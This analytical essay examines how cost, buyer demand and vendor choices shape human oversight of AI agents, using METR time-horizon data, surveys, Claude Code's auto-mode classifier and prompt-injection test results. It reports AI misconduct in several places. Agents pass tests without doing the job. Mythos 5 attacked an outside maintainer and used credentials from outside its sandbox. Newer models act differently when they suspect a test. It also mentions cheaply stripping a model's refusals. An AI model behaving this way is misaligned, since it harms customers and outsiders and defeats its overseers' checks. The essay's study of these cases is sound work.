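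The formula also treats all the work in a failed attempt as wasted. In practice, a programmer may be able to repair nearly finished work in an hour, or restart the agent from the last point where the work was sound. A buyer can also divide the task. If the 40 hours split cleanly into five eight-hour parts, the agent completes each part 65% of the time, and a failure wastes only one part. With the same 20% review of every attempt, the whole job costs about $2,900.

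| Arrangement for the 40-hour task | Computing | Review | Work by a person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person does it | – | – | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Agent retries the whole task, with review of every attempt | $2,600 | $4,500 | – | $7,100 |
| Tests discard failures, with review of the attempt that passes | $2,600 | $1,200 | – | $3,800 |
| Five separate parts, with review of every attempt | $1,100 | $1,800 | – | $2,900 |
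| Agent tries once, and a person takes over if it fails | $700 | $1,200 | $4,400 | $6,300 |

The cheapest arrangement in the table also has the most frequent human checks, which supports Drexler's expectation that buyers would choose bounded services, at least for work that divides easily. But dividing work requires someone to define the parts and combine the results, and a reviewer who can judge each part before the rest exists. METR deliberately chooses tasks that do not divide this way. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

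Another assumption is that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. METR reports that GPT-5, which has a T50 of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of tasks of about 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A buyer could pay for retries forever on a task the agent always fails, so a sensible buyer would stop after a failure or two and give the job to a person, as in the last row of the table. With a single attempt, the agent is still worth trying only if S > r + m/w, so the 15% limit on review holds even if retrying is useless.

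Finally, the comparison assumes that the person succeeds every time and needs no reviewer. The people METR tested succeeded only about half the time on tasks of around an hour and a half, as Ord noted, though they lacked the background an employee would have. Companies also review their employees' work. If these costs were included, an agent could need more review than the table shows and still cost no more than a person.

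### METR's newest horizons and the post's forecasts

The forum post projected, from its prices and formulas, that costs would hold agents back for some time. It started from a T50 of about five hours in February 2026 and used a doubling time of seven months, the average since 2019. At that pace, T50 would have reached 10 hours in September 2026 and 40 hours in November 2027.

Agents reached that level about a year early. METR published new results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task leading models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. The post's starting point was already out of date when the post appeared, because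 Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, had a measured T50 of about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), a forecaster who now works at METR, describes making the same kind of error. In January Cotra had guessed 24 hours for the end of the year, but by early March thought that much too low.

If a working week is GPT-6 Astra's T50, the 40-hour task now takes two attempts on average. At the post's prices, that is $1,400 of computing and $2,400 of review, well below the person's $6,000. Even at $0.50 per step, the higher price the post expected for a model this capable, the total is $5,600. A company can therefore spend 20% of the task time reviewing each attempt at a week's work and still save money. The pressure to cut review is now on longer jobs. The limit on review is 21% of the task time for two weeks of work and 4% for a month's work, which is less than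 seven hours for each attempt at a 160-hour task.

These figures are less precise than they look, because METR has had trouble measuring long tasks. In May 2026 it warned that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. METR says the suite of about 230 tasks it used that spring had none longer than 30 hours. It had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks it put at eight hours or more, and had estimated the length of the rest. METR found that one person's time on a task was usually within a factor of three of the true length, and an estimate was usually within a factor of four. Cotra gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

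Small changes in the analysis also change the result. Opus 4.6 sometimes failed on very easy tasks, which flattened the fitted curve. When METR counted every task under 15 minutes as a success, the estimated T50 fell from 12 hours to 9, even though this improved the model's record. Leaving out the tasks METR had made public reduced it to about 7 hours. The November update adds much longer tasks, but their lengths are also estimates.

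Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that METR's tasks barely get harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes, then get steadily harder, so going from 30 minutes to five hours is a much bigger advance than going from 3 minutes to 30. METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, with full instructions and a clear test of success. METR compares its human times to those of a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and their results dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of using automatic scoring.

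### Why agents got checkable work first

The gap between AI performance on tidy and messy work grows when success depends on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research organisation. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that scored highest on its index of AI capabilities.

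Part of the explanation is that AI systems are easiest to train on tasks where a program can score thousands of attempts without a person. A program can test code and check mathematical answers, but it may take a year to find out whether a research direction was a good choice.

The cost formula gives a second explanation. When software can check an attempt, r is close to zero, and the agent pays for itself on tasks up to about five times as long as its T50. When a person has to spend 20% of the task time checking each attempt, the limit is about twice its T50. Software companies already had many of the tests they needed, because they had written them to check their own programmers' work. So programming was both the best field for training agents and the cheapest one for buyers to use them in.

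But an agent may find a way to pass the tests without doing the job. METR uses programs to search its results for this kind of cheating, then has several people examine the suspicious runs before it settles the scores. A company that relies on tests alone doesn't have this human review.

In a survey reported in *The Fast and Spurious* (2025), developers who were frequent users of AI said they produced more code, but saw little or no improvement in how often it passed its tests. Some complained that colleagues now had to work out what the generated code did. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) examined code changes proposed by five AI agents. Reviewers wrote more comments, on average, on changes from four of the agents than on changes from people. Yet teams accepted changes from all five agents faster than changes from people, possibly because some of the agents'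 changes were simpler.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurements of what happens to review inside one company. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. The company measured output in merged pull requests, which are code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they are added to the product. The paper uses records of 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers, from January 2024 to April 2026.

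Developers began using AI in different months, so the researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started and kept growing with use, reaching twice its earlier level after roughly nine months. The company came close to its target in April 2026, the tenth month. Extra working days accounted for at most a fifth of the gain. The added pull requests were larger than before, so developers had not just split their work into smaller pieces. By the end, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written code.

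Pull requests per reviewer also doubled. Within months of the order, automatic review covered more pull requests than human review, and the remaining human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. Nobody had announced a decision to reduce human review, but the company had set a target for output and none for how carefully people checked it.

The rates at which developers reversed merged changes and later fixed them stayed flat. This is evidence that the company got its extra output without more errors per change, at least of the kinds it noticed. Perhaps much of the earlier human review had added little, or the automatic reviewers did the job well enough. An AI reviewer can replace less human review if it overlooks the same faults as the agent. In the 40-hour example, where 27% of attempts succeed, if a reviewer passed all the good work and caught half of the failures, only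 42% of the approved work would be sound.

Other companies may see smaller gains. This one paid for unlimited use of AI tools, and He and colleagues regard its results as closer to an upper bound than an average. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because the developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. The gain barely appeared in the company's older code.

If developers make twice as many changes and the rate of reversals and fixes stays the same, the total number of reversals and fixes roughly doubles. Developers also reverse a change only after someone finds a fault in it, so a change that exposes customers' data without anyone noticing could stay in the product for years and never count as an error.

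## What buyers of AI pay for and permit

The software company that doubled its output let human review shrink, but its managers had ordered the increase. Other buyers might restrict agents because they want predictable results, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. If buyers care enough about predictability, demand could keep agents within narrow limits without regulation. In 2025 most businesses did set such limits, but programmers who use agents every day have been loosening theirs.

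### Agents that stop after a few steps

*Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) provides the most detailed evidence about businesses. Between April and November 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed the teams behind 20 systems and surveyed 306 people who build agents, 86 of whom had a system in regular use or on trial. The paper uses "agent" broadly, so many of these systems are workflows in the sense used here.

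Of the 60 builders who answered, 68% said their system takes at most 10 steps before a person intervenes, and 47% said it takes fewer than five. Of the 20 teams interviewed, 16 had fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. For example, one system that helps clinicians get insurers to approve treatment always looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, and then identifies risks. The model decides only how to carry out each stage. Only one team let its agent explore freely, in a sealed test environment with strict automated checks.

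The teams mostly attributed these limits to the need for reliability. In the survey, 38% of builders ranked technical performance, which includes reliability, as their top priority, compared with 17% for compliance and 3% for governance. One team's agent could read a running system and write a fault report but could not change the system. Another's recommended a repair and left an engineer to carry it out, which makes it a tool. A buyer who cannot make an agent's errors less frequent can still reduce the harm from each one by restricting the agent's access.

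Speed mattered less than Gwern's argument implies. About two-thirds of the builders said their users could wait minutes or longer for a response, and 15 of the 20 systems could run in the background, some of them overnight. Teams reported that an agent taking several minutes was still about ten times faster than a person at the same work. For such work, the pressure to drop human checks comes mainly from wages. That may be enough to get the checks dropped, since 72% of builders said they wanted to reduce hours of human work.

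These figures are rough. The 60 builders were volunteers whom the researchers reached through a conference, an online course and professional networks. Even with a random sample of that size, the 68% would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. Pan and colleagues present the study as evidence of how teams think, not of how common each design is. They are now working on direct audits of running systems.

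The dates matter more, because the best models these teams used were Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, and leading agents can now finish far longer tasks. A limit of ten steps might reflect what customers want, or only what the models of 2025 could do reliably. Pan and colleagues think frequent human checks could last as a deliberate design choice. But 83% of the builders who had compared agents with ordinary software or human work preferred agents.

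### How programmers loosen the controls

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines users' behaviour directly through records of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. New users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Among users with 750 sessions or more, the share was above 40%, according to a summary of the study on jc-aiwiki.

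Anthropic favours the explanation that people come to trust the agent as they use it, but adds that some users may have wanted to give it more independence from the start and taken time to change the settings. The most experienced users were also unusually heavy users, who may always have been less cautious than the rest. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared the following February, so anyone who reached 750 sessions had run about five a day. If cautious people also tended to give up on the product, the share would rise with experience even if nobody changed their habits.

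Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn runs from the user's message until the agent stops.) So some of them seem to have switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. This keeps a person involved and takes less of their time, but it works only while they are watching, and interrupting the agent cannot recall an email it has already sent.

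Most turns were short, with a median of about 45 seconds. The growth was in the longest turns, roughly one in a thousand, which went from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. Because the increase was smooth and did not jump when new models came out, Anthropic concludes that users give models less freedom than they could handle. It also cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 had a T50 of nearly five hours. That comparison is weak because T50 measures how long the work would take a human, and an agent that does five hours of human work in 45 minutes is already using all the freedom it can handle.

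In August 2026 Anthropic also reported that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* treats this as a sign that approval can become a habit, and the company used the figure to justify a new default with fewer requests. Habit is plausible, since Anthropic reports elsewhere that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the product. But a careful reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were harmless. Even if users refuse only 3% of requests, a task with 30 requests has a 60% chance of at least one refusal, assuming refusals are independent. To find out whether the checks work, someone would have to plant harmful requests and measure how often users refuse them.

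Programmers can also relax their oversight of AI more easily than most buyers, because they already have tests and can often reverse a change. Their habits are therefore a better guide to what other buyers will do once mistakes are easy to find and undo than to what a hospital or bank would allow now.

### A fall from 75% to 56% in a month

In July and August 2026, VentureBeat, a technology news site, asked firms with at least 100 employees whether they would let an agent release a change to a live system based on automated checks alone. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reported that among firms using autonomous agents, the share that already allowed this for some changes or planned to within a year fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. The share that expected to keep human approval rose from 20% to 42%.

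The July survey had 108 respondents and the August survey 140. In August 16% did not use agents, which leaves about 118 firms that did. If the proportion was the same in July, about 91 firms used agents then. For random samples of those sizes, the margin of error on a 19-point fall is about 13 points either way. Chance alone is then unlikely to explain the fall, but its true size could be anywhere from about 6 to 32 points.

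The samples were not random, though. Each month, VentureBeat surveyed a separate group of its readers and panel members who had chosen to take part. The August group contained more people with the final say over AI purchases, but that alone doesn't explain the fall, because Plumb found that the share also fell among those people, from 88% to 61%. The groups' companies could still have differed in industry, size, or the jobs they gave their agents.

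An earlier survey makes it less likely that July's result was a fluke. VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* reports that in June, 66% of 157 respondents allowed unreviewed releases or were working towards them, and 22% ruled them out. The respondents included firms with no agents. If those firms made up the remaining 12%, the share among users of agents would have been 75%, the same as in July. August's result would then reflect either the start of a change or an unusual sample, and only later surveys can show which.

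The June survey also helps to separate plans from practice.

| Share of all respondents | June (157) | August (140) | Change | Approximate margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already allow some unreviewed releases | 34% | 27% | −7 points | ±10 points |
| Plan to within a year | 33% | 20% | −13 points | ±10 points |
| Rule it out for the foreseeable future | 22% | 35% | +13 points | ±10 points |

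The fall in current practice is so small that chance could explain it even in a random sample. Most of the change is in what firms expect to do, and a manager can revise a forecast without changing how the firm operates. The August figures are reasonable evidence that some buyers grew more hesitant, but they do not show that many firms put a person back where they had removed one.

### Where words and conduct differ

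Buyers' answers to a July 2025 survey matched the behavior Pan and colleagues found. Harvard Business Review Analytic Services surveyed 603 business and technology leaders, and Fortune (2025) reported that 43% trusted agents only with limited or routine tasks, while 39% kept them to supervised or less important work. Workato, which sells automation software, and Amazon Web Services sponsored the survey, and neither had an obvious reason to exaggerate buyers' caution.

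A year later the match was poorer. In VentureBeat's June survey, only 5% of respondents said they fully trusted automated tests of agents, yet 34% already let some changes go live based on those tests alone. At least 29% of the firms were therefore relying on tests they did not fully trust. That can be sensible for a low-risk change that someone can quickly reverse. It is harder to defend when nobody would notice an error, and only 23% of firms had live monitoring that checked whether the agent's answers were right. About half monitored only whether the agent was running properly, which would not reveal a wrong answer.

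In VentureBeat's July survey, about half of the firms said that in the past year an AI feature had passed their tests and then failed a customer. Those firms trusted the tests less than other firms did but were more likely to be removing people from decisions about releases. Renascence's *85% of companies burned by an AI mistake are racing to cut* (2026) gives the share in its title, though the figure is based on only about 50 firms. This finding seems to count against Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect badly controlled products to lose customers, but heavy use of agents could explain both the failures and the removal of people. A firm that uses agents heavily has more chances to see one fail and more to gain from removing reviewers. Still, the survey shows that a failure in front of customers often did not end a firm's plans for more autonomy.

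Buyers also planned to spend more on human review. In August, 30% of respondents expected it to be their fastest-growing investment in reliability, ahead of the 21% who named automated testing. A firm can do both by letting harmless changes through without review and assigning its reviewers to the rest. On long tasks, where review can be the largest expense, this saves money.

### Predictable agents that do harm

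Buyers' caution protects other people only to the extent that predictable products are also safe, and often they aren't. Suppose a travel company has an agent that collects hotel prices every night. On 99 nights out of 100 it delivers a complete and correct table. It also sends so many requests to small hotels' websites that some of the sites stop taking bookings until morning. The company has a very reliable product and no reason to look for the damage. A rival's agent is safer, but erratic and annoying to use. It never sends a website more than one request a second, but it stops to ask for permission at different points on different nights and fails to finish a quarter of its tables.

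An AI agent's harmful behavior can be predictable. For example, Claude Mythos 5 attacked the outside maintainer every time AISI's researchers let it continue without an explicit ban. A test that measured only how consistently the agent behaved would have given it a perfect score.

Measurements of many agents also show the two qualities changing separately. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* finds that agents' safety and calibration (how well their confidence matches their actual success) have improved noticeably, while their consistency (whether they get the same result when repeating an identical task) has hardly changed. The researchers take this as a sign that developers improve what they deliberately aim at. A buyer who demands consistency may well get it, but has no assurance of getting safety too.

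Many of the limits that buyers now place on AI for their own benefit also protect outsiders. An agent with read-only access to a system cannot delete a customer's records, whatever the reason for the restriction. Pan and colleagues found that teams put correctness ahead of security and treated security largely as a by-product of restricted designs, even though 69% of the systems retrieved confidential data. Outsiders are protected in this way only as long as buyers need the restrictions.

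A hypothetical example shows when a buyer would stop paying for human checks. Suppose a check costs $8 per task and catches every wrong action. Without it, each wrong action would cost the buyer $200 and outsiders $600.

| Share of tasks with a wrong action | Buyer's loss prevented per task | Outsiders' loss prevented per task | Does the $8 check pay for the buyer? | Does it pay when outsiders count? |
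|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $10 | $30 | Yes | Yes |
| 2% | $4 | $12 | No | Yes |
| 0.5% | $1 | $3 | No | No |

The buyer stops checking once wrong actions fall below 4% of tasks, but the check is worth its cost to everyone combined until the rate falls below 1%. Between 4% and 1%, greater reliability leads the buyer to drop a check that outsiders still need, which can increase the total harm to them. If the rate falls from 5% to 2% and the buyer goes from full checking to none, outsiders' losses rise from nothing to $12 per task.

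### Cheap models and other people's risks

Some of the cheapest capable models come from China, and US officials have warned against them, so buyers' choice of model is another test of how they weigh risk. In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published a joint report, *Beijing's AI Playbook*. It concerns open-weight models, whose developers publish the models' numerical values so that anyone can download, adapt and run them. It concludes that American businesses increasingly adopt Chinese open-weight models because they are inexpensive, easy to customise and competitive with leading American systems.

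The House committees investigated three companies. Airbnb runs adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, which handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts and summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash, the food delivery company, had approved and put into use 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor coding product, on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *House Committees Say Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor Maker Anysphere Use Chinese Open-Weight* (2026), the part of the committees' report that Bot Mutiny reviewed contains no accusation that any of the three broke the law.

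Price seems to matter most to buyers with a great many small jobs. If a cheaper model saved Airbnb one cent, a hypothetical figure, on each of its 330,000 daily jobs, it would save the company about $1.2 million a year. But 17 of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed used closed models from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, because even an expensive model cost very little compared with the wages of the doctors or engineers whose time it saved. The few teams that chose open models had very large volumes of work or rules against sharing their data.

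Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, said in an interview for Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026) that companies will always ignore security and safety to get a lower upfront cost. Airbnb does not quite fit that claim, because it runs the Chinese models on servers in the United States. The committees accept that this greatly reduces the risk of user data going directly to China, as IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports. A leak of guests' data would hurt Airbnb itself, so it has good reason to pay to avoid that risk.

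Open models had attractions besides price. In their letter to DoorDash, published in House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026), the chairmen acknowledged that open models let firms avoid depending on a few suppliers. A downloaded model also stays the same until its owner changes it. Some teams in Pan and colleagues' study kept old models running because a newer one would break their systems, so a buyer who wants predictability may have a reason to choose an open model whatever its price.

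The risks that remain fall largely on other people. The chairmen compare these models with the cheap network equipment that small American carriers bought from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE despite an official warning in 2012. Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to replace the equipment, a cost that was not included in the prices the carriers had compared. Misuse is another example. According to the committees, reducing one Chinese model's refusal rate for harmful requests from about 95% to between 3% and 6% cost an estimated $4,400. A business that uses such a model to summarise phone calls loses nothing when a criminal removes the safeguards from another copy.

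The report is weak evidence about how many buyers think this way. The chairmen were arguing for restrictions on Chinese models, and they selected companies that used them. They also report that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading website for open models over a year, but some of those downloads may be hobbyists' experiments. No company in the report had to choose between two equally good models, one riskier and one more expensive, so the report can't be used to measure how much weight buyers give to risk.

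Cursor's customers could not have made that choice, because the origin of Composer 2 became public only after an independent developer identified the Moonshot model inside it. Their purchases are therefore no evidence of how much they cared. The chairmen want suppliers to provide an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside each product. If buyers had such lists and kept choosing the same products, that would be much better evidence that they were willing to accept the risk for the price.

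## What AI companies have chosen to sell

Between 2022 and 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic went from selling chat assistants, which leave every action to a person, to selling agents that can work for hours. The companies released each new product with checks, some of which they later relaxed or automated.

### From the chat window to the browser

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it could only write text. In 2023 OpenAI let it read web pages, run code it had written, and call other companies' services through plugins.

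Google released Project Mariner, a prototype agent that could operate a web browser, in December 2024. At a 2025 conference, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced that Mariner could handle several tasks at once and learn a kind of task from a single demonstration, according to *If Anyone Builds It*.

OpenAI released its browser agent, Operator, in January 2025. The company's *Introducing Operator* (2025) describes a system that looks at a page, clicks and types, so it can order groceries or fill in forms on websites designed for people. Operator handed control to the user for passwords and payment details. It was supposed to ask for approval before any significant action, such as placing an order or sending an email, and the user had to watch it work on email and financial sites. It declined banking transactions and decisions about job applications. A separate model looked for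 suspicious behaviour and could pause the task.

Operator needed these checks. Keegan reported in *OpenAI's "Operator" is here to slowly take over your computer* that in early tests it made a mistake with real consequences 13% of the time, such as emailing the wrong person or getting a medicine reminder wrong. If mistakes were independent, someone who gave it ten tasks would have had a 75% chance of at least one such mistake. Google's agent, Mariner, was probably no more dependable. The Decoder reported that on a test using real websites, Operator's model succeeded 87% of the time and Mariner up to 90.5%.

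At first, only American subscribers to OpenAI's Pro plan could use Operator, on a separate website. By July 2025, users could select it as "agent mode" from a menu inside ChatGPT. OpenAI's announcement had also mentioned a second group of customers, companies that wanted "higher rates of conversion", meaning that more visitors buy something. So some of the demand for agents came from shops, which gain from a quick purchase whether or not the shopper checked it carefully.

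### How approval became automatic

Claude Code, which Anthropic released in early 2025, could change files and run commands on a programmer's computer. By default it asked permission each time. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls this setting purposefully conservative, but says it meant users couldn't start a large task and walk away. Users who disliked the interruptions could turn off every check or confine the agent to a sandbox, a sealed-off environment. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new thing the agent may do.

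Anthropic introduced a third option, auto mode, on 24 March 2026, according to the newsletter *Anthropic Unveils 'Auto Mode' for Claude Code*. In this mode, an AI system called a classifier checks each action before it runs, allowing those it judges safe and blocking those it judges risky. If an action is blocked, Claude has to find another way or ask the user. Auto mode began as a preview that Anthropic recommended using in isolated environments. On 14 August, it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, and in October Anthropic announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps.

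By August, Anthropic had evidence that the classifier did this job better than people. It had hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands, or 13.6%, while the classifier blocked 937, or 89%. Using both checks would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, only six more than the classifier alone.

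The testers had no code of their own at risk, though, and programmers working on their own projects may pay more attention. Testers also became less careful as the requests added up, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. A design that asked people about only a few serious actions might therefore get much better answers. Claude Code's users seem to think harder about larger questions, since they reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes but only 3% of its permission requests. Auto mode is a small step towards such a design, because it goes back to asking the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session.

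The evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But these percentages don't show how common such harm was across all sessions, because the system may have flagged the two kinds at different rates. If, hypothetically, it had flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, serious harm would have been slightly more common in auto mode overall. Users also chose their own mode, perhaps to suit the task.

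Whether auto mode loosens control depends on what a user did before. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions already started with all the checks off, and the classifier adds a safeguard for those users. The software company Gusto adopted auto mode because constant requests were pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks. A programmer who used to read every request carefully loses a check unless they change the setting back. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves before high-stakes changes to live systems.

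OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar feature called Auto-review. Anthropic paid a company called Trajectory Labs to test both products against prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent will read. The attacks succeeded 19% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with full access and 5.8% with Auto-review. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against its latest models with all the checks off, so nearly all of their resistance came from the models rather than the automated check. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review before Anthropic published the results.

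### One person, many agents

Approving each action becomes impractical when one person directs a team of agents. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) describes how dozens of agents under one researcher took 11 days to write a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Anthropic published in September 2026. A newer model did the same job in 30 hours, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). If 30 agents each asked for permission every two minutes, the researcher would get a request every four seconds.

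In mathematics, a proof checker accepts or rejects the finished work, so nobody has to approve the steps. Companies whose work is harder to check have moved human review to the end. At Nuro, a self-driving company, agents run research experiments overnight and engineers review the resulting code changes in the morning. Adobe's engineers likewise receive finished changes to the company's pricing pages, which cover more than 90 countries. Review at the end can catch a wrong price before customers see it, but it can't undo anything the agent did to other systems overnight. Auto mode's classifier has to catch that kind of action.

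### How much of the demand is for agents?

The companies' usage figures suggest strong demand among programmers. Anthropic reports that business users who adopted auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests than other users, though the difference partly reflects who chose to adopt it. Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees. Neither figure measures how much customers would pay for an agent if the same model were also available as a tool.

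Revenue would be a better measure, but a Claude subscription covers both chat and agents, so its price doesn't show which one the customer wanted. Sellers who charge by use have a clear reason to prefer long tasks. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens (pieces of words) that it reads and $40 per million that it writes, so a chat reply that reads 1,000 tokens and writes 500 brings in 2.8 cents. The 40-hour job in the earlier cost example used $704 of computing per attempt, as much as about 25,000 such replies. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advertised that Fable 5's lead over the company's other models grew with the length and complexity of the task, so the company's most expensive model is easiest to sell for long tasks.

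However, the way Anthropic introduced auto mode doesn't fit this motive very well. Subscribers pay a fixed fee, so longer agent runs raise Anthropic's costs without raising its revenue, at least until subscribers need a bigger plan. Yet Anthropic changed the default for subscribers first. It left auto mode optional for customers who pay by the token, saying that those customers' administrators needed time to review the change. It also stopped charging subscribers for the classifier's computing. If Anthropic's main aim had been to sell more tokens, it would probably have started with the customers who pay by the token.

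### Safeguards that customers notice

Anthropic has also sold products it deliberately made less useful. Since June 2026 it has offered its most capable model in two forms. Claude Fable is available to everyone and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while Claude Mythos has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted organisations. When someone asked Fable 5 about a restricted topic, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic set the safeguards cautiously, so they also caught some harmless requests. They took effect in less than 5% of sessions on average.

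The next version makes it possible to estimate how much the safeguards reduce performance. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) points out that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Fable scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of coding agents. The safeguards caused the loss even though the tasks had nothing to do with hacking. That is a large handicap when competing models score so closely. On version 4.0 of the same test, the Chinese company Moonshot reported a gap of only 0.7 points between its newest model and Claude Opus 5.5.

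Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 models explains that the company chose a wider safety margin because the new model was better at hacking, and accepted that this would block some harmless work. This is one of the clearest cases of a company making its product visibly worse for customers in order to protect outsiders. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the newer safeguards on Fable 5.2 stopped 55% fewer requests in early tests, and that Anthropic considers them no weaker than the previous ones. If so, customers have benefited without any added risk to outsiders. But customers notice when a safeguard blocks a harmless request, whereas a harmful request that gets through may be discovered much later or never. Companies therefore face much stronger commercial pressure to block fewer harmless requests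 than to let fewer harmful ones through.

### Agents that stay in the sandbox

Later Claude models also seem to respect limits better. Anthropic puts its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and records whether they use credentials or files from outside it. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. Mythos 5 was also responsible for most of the harmful actions in AISI's July tests. After those incidents, Anthropic raised its assessment from "very low" to "low" for the risk that misaligned models, which pursue aims their makers didn't intend, would cause catastrophic harm.

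One would expect a market to reward this kind of improvement. The credentials and files outside a sandbox usually belong to the customer, so a model that uses them without permission puts the customer at risk. Publicity about the July incidents gave Anthropic another reason to fix the problem.

The fall may be smaller in ordinary use than in the tests, because newer models more often suspect that someone is testing them. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points to a separate set of audits, in which a judge model concluded that such suspicion had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Anthropic says little about how the suspicion changed the models' behaviour.

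Suppose Mythos 5.2 behaved well whenever it suspected a test and misused outside files at a fixed rate otherwise. If it suspected a test in 43% of the sandbox scenarios, its 3.1% average would imply a misuse rate of about 5.4% when it didn't suspect one. For that rate to be 39%, as with Mythos 5, it would need to have suspected a test in 92% of the scenarios. The 43% figure comes from different scenarios, so the share in the sandbox tests could differ. The fall in misuse is probably real, but its size in ordinary work is uncertain.

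Anthropic made auto mode the default in August, when Fable 5, the same underlying model as Mythos 5, was on general sale. It therefore removed routine human approvals before releasing Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, which mostly stayed within their limits, and relied on the classifier in the meantime. Narayanan and Kapoor could point to the classifier as an improved control that came with the extra freedom, though Gwern could reply that people stopped checking as soon as a machine could do it.

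### A model with less training in hacking

Moonshot AI went further than adding safeguards to Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model it released in October 2026, and removed part of what the model could learn. A company can't recall an open-weight model, and others can easily remove its refusals, so the only lasting limits are those the company builds into the model's abilities before release.

According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot did not set out to teach its model to hack, but the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws rose steadily with further training. Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the later trial-and-error training. It removed both and kept the general coding tasks. It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, giving it three attempts to take control of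 each program. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results alongside those of two other open-weight models.

| Model | Share of hacking tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
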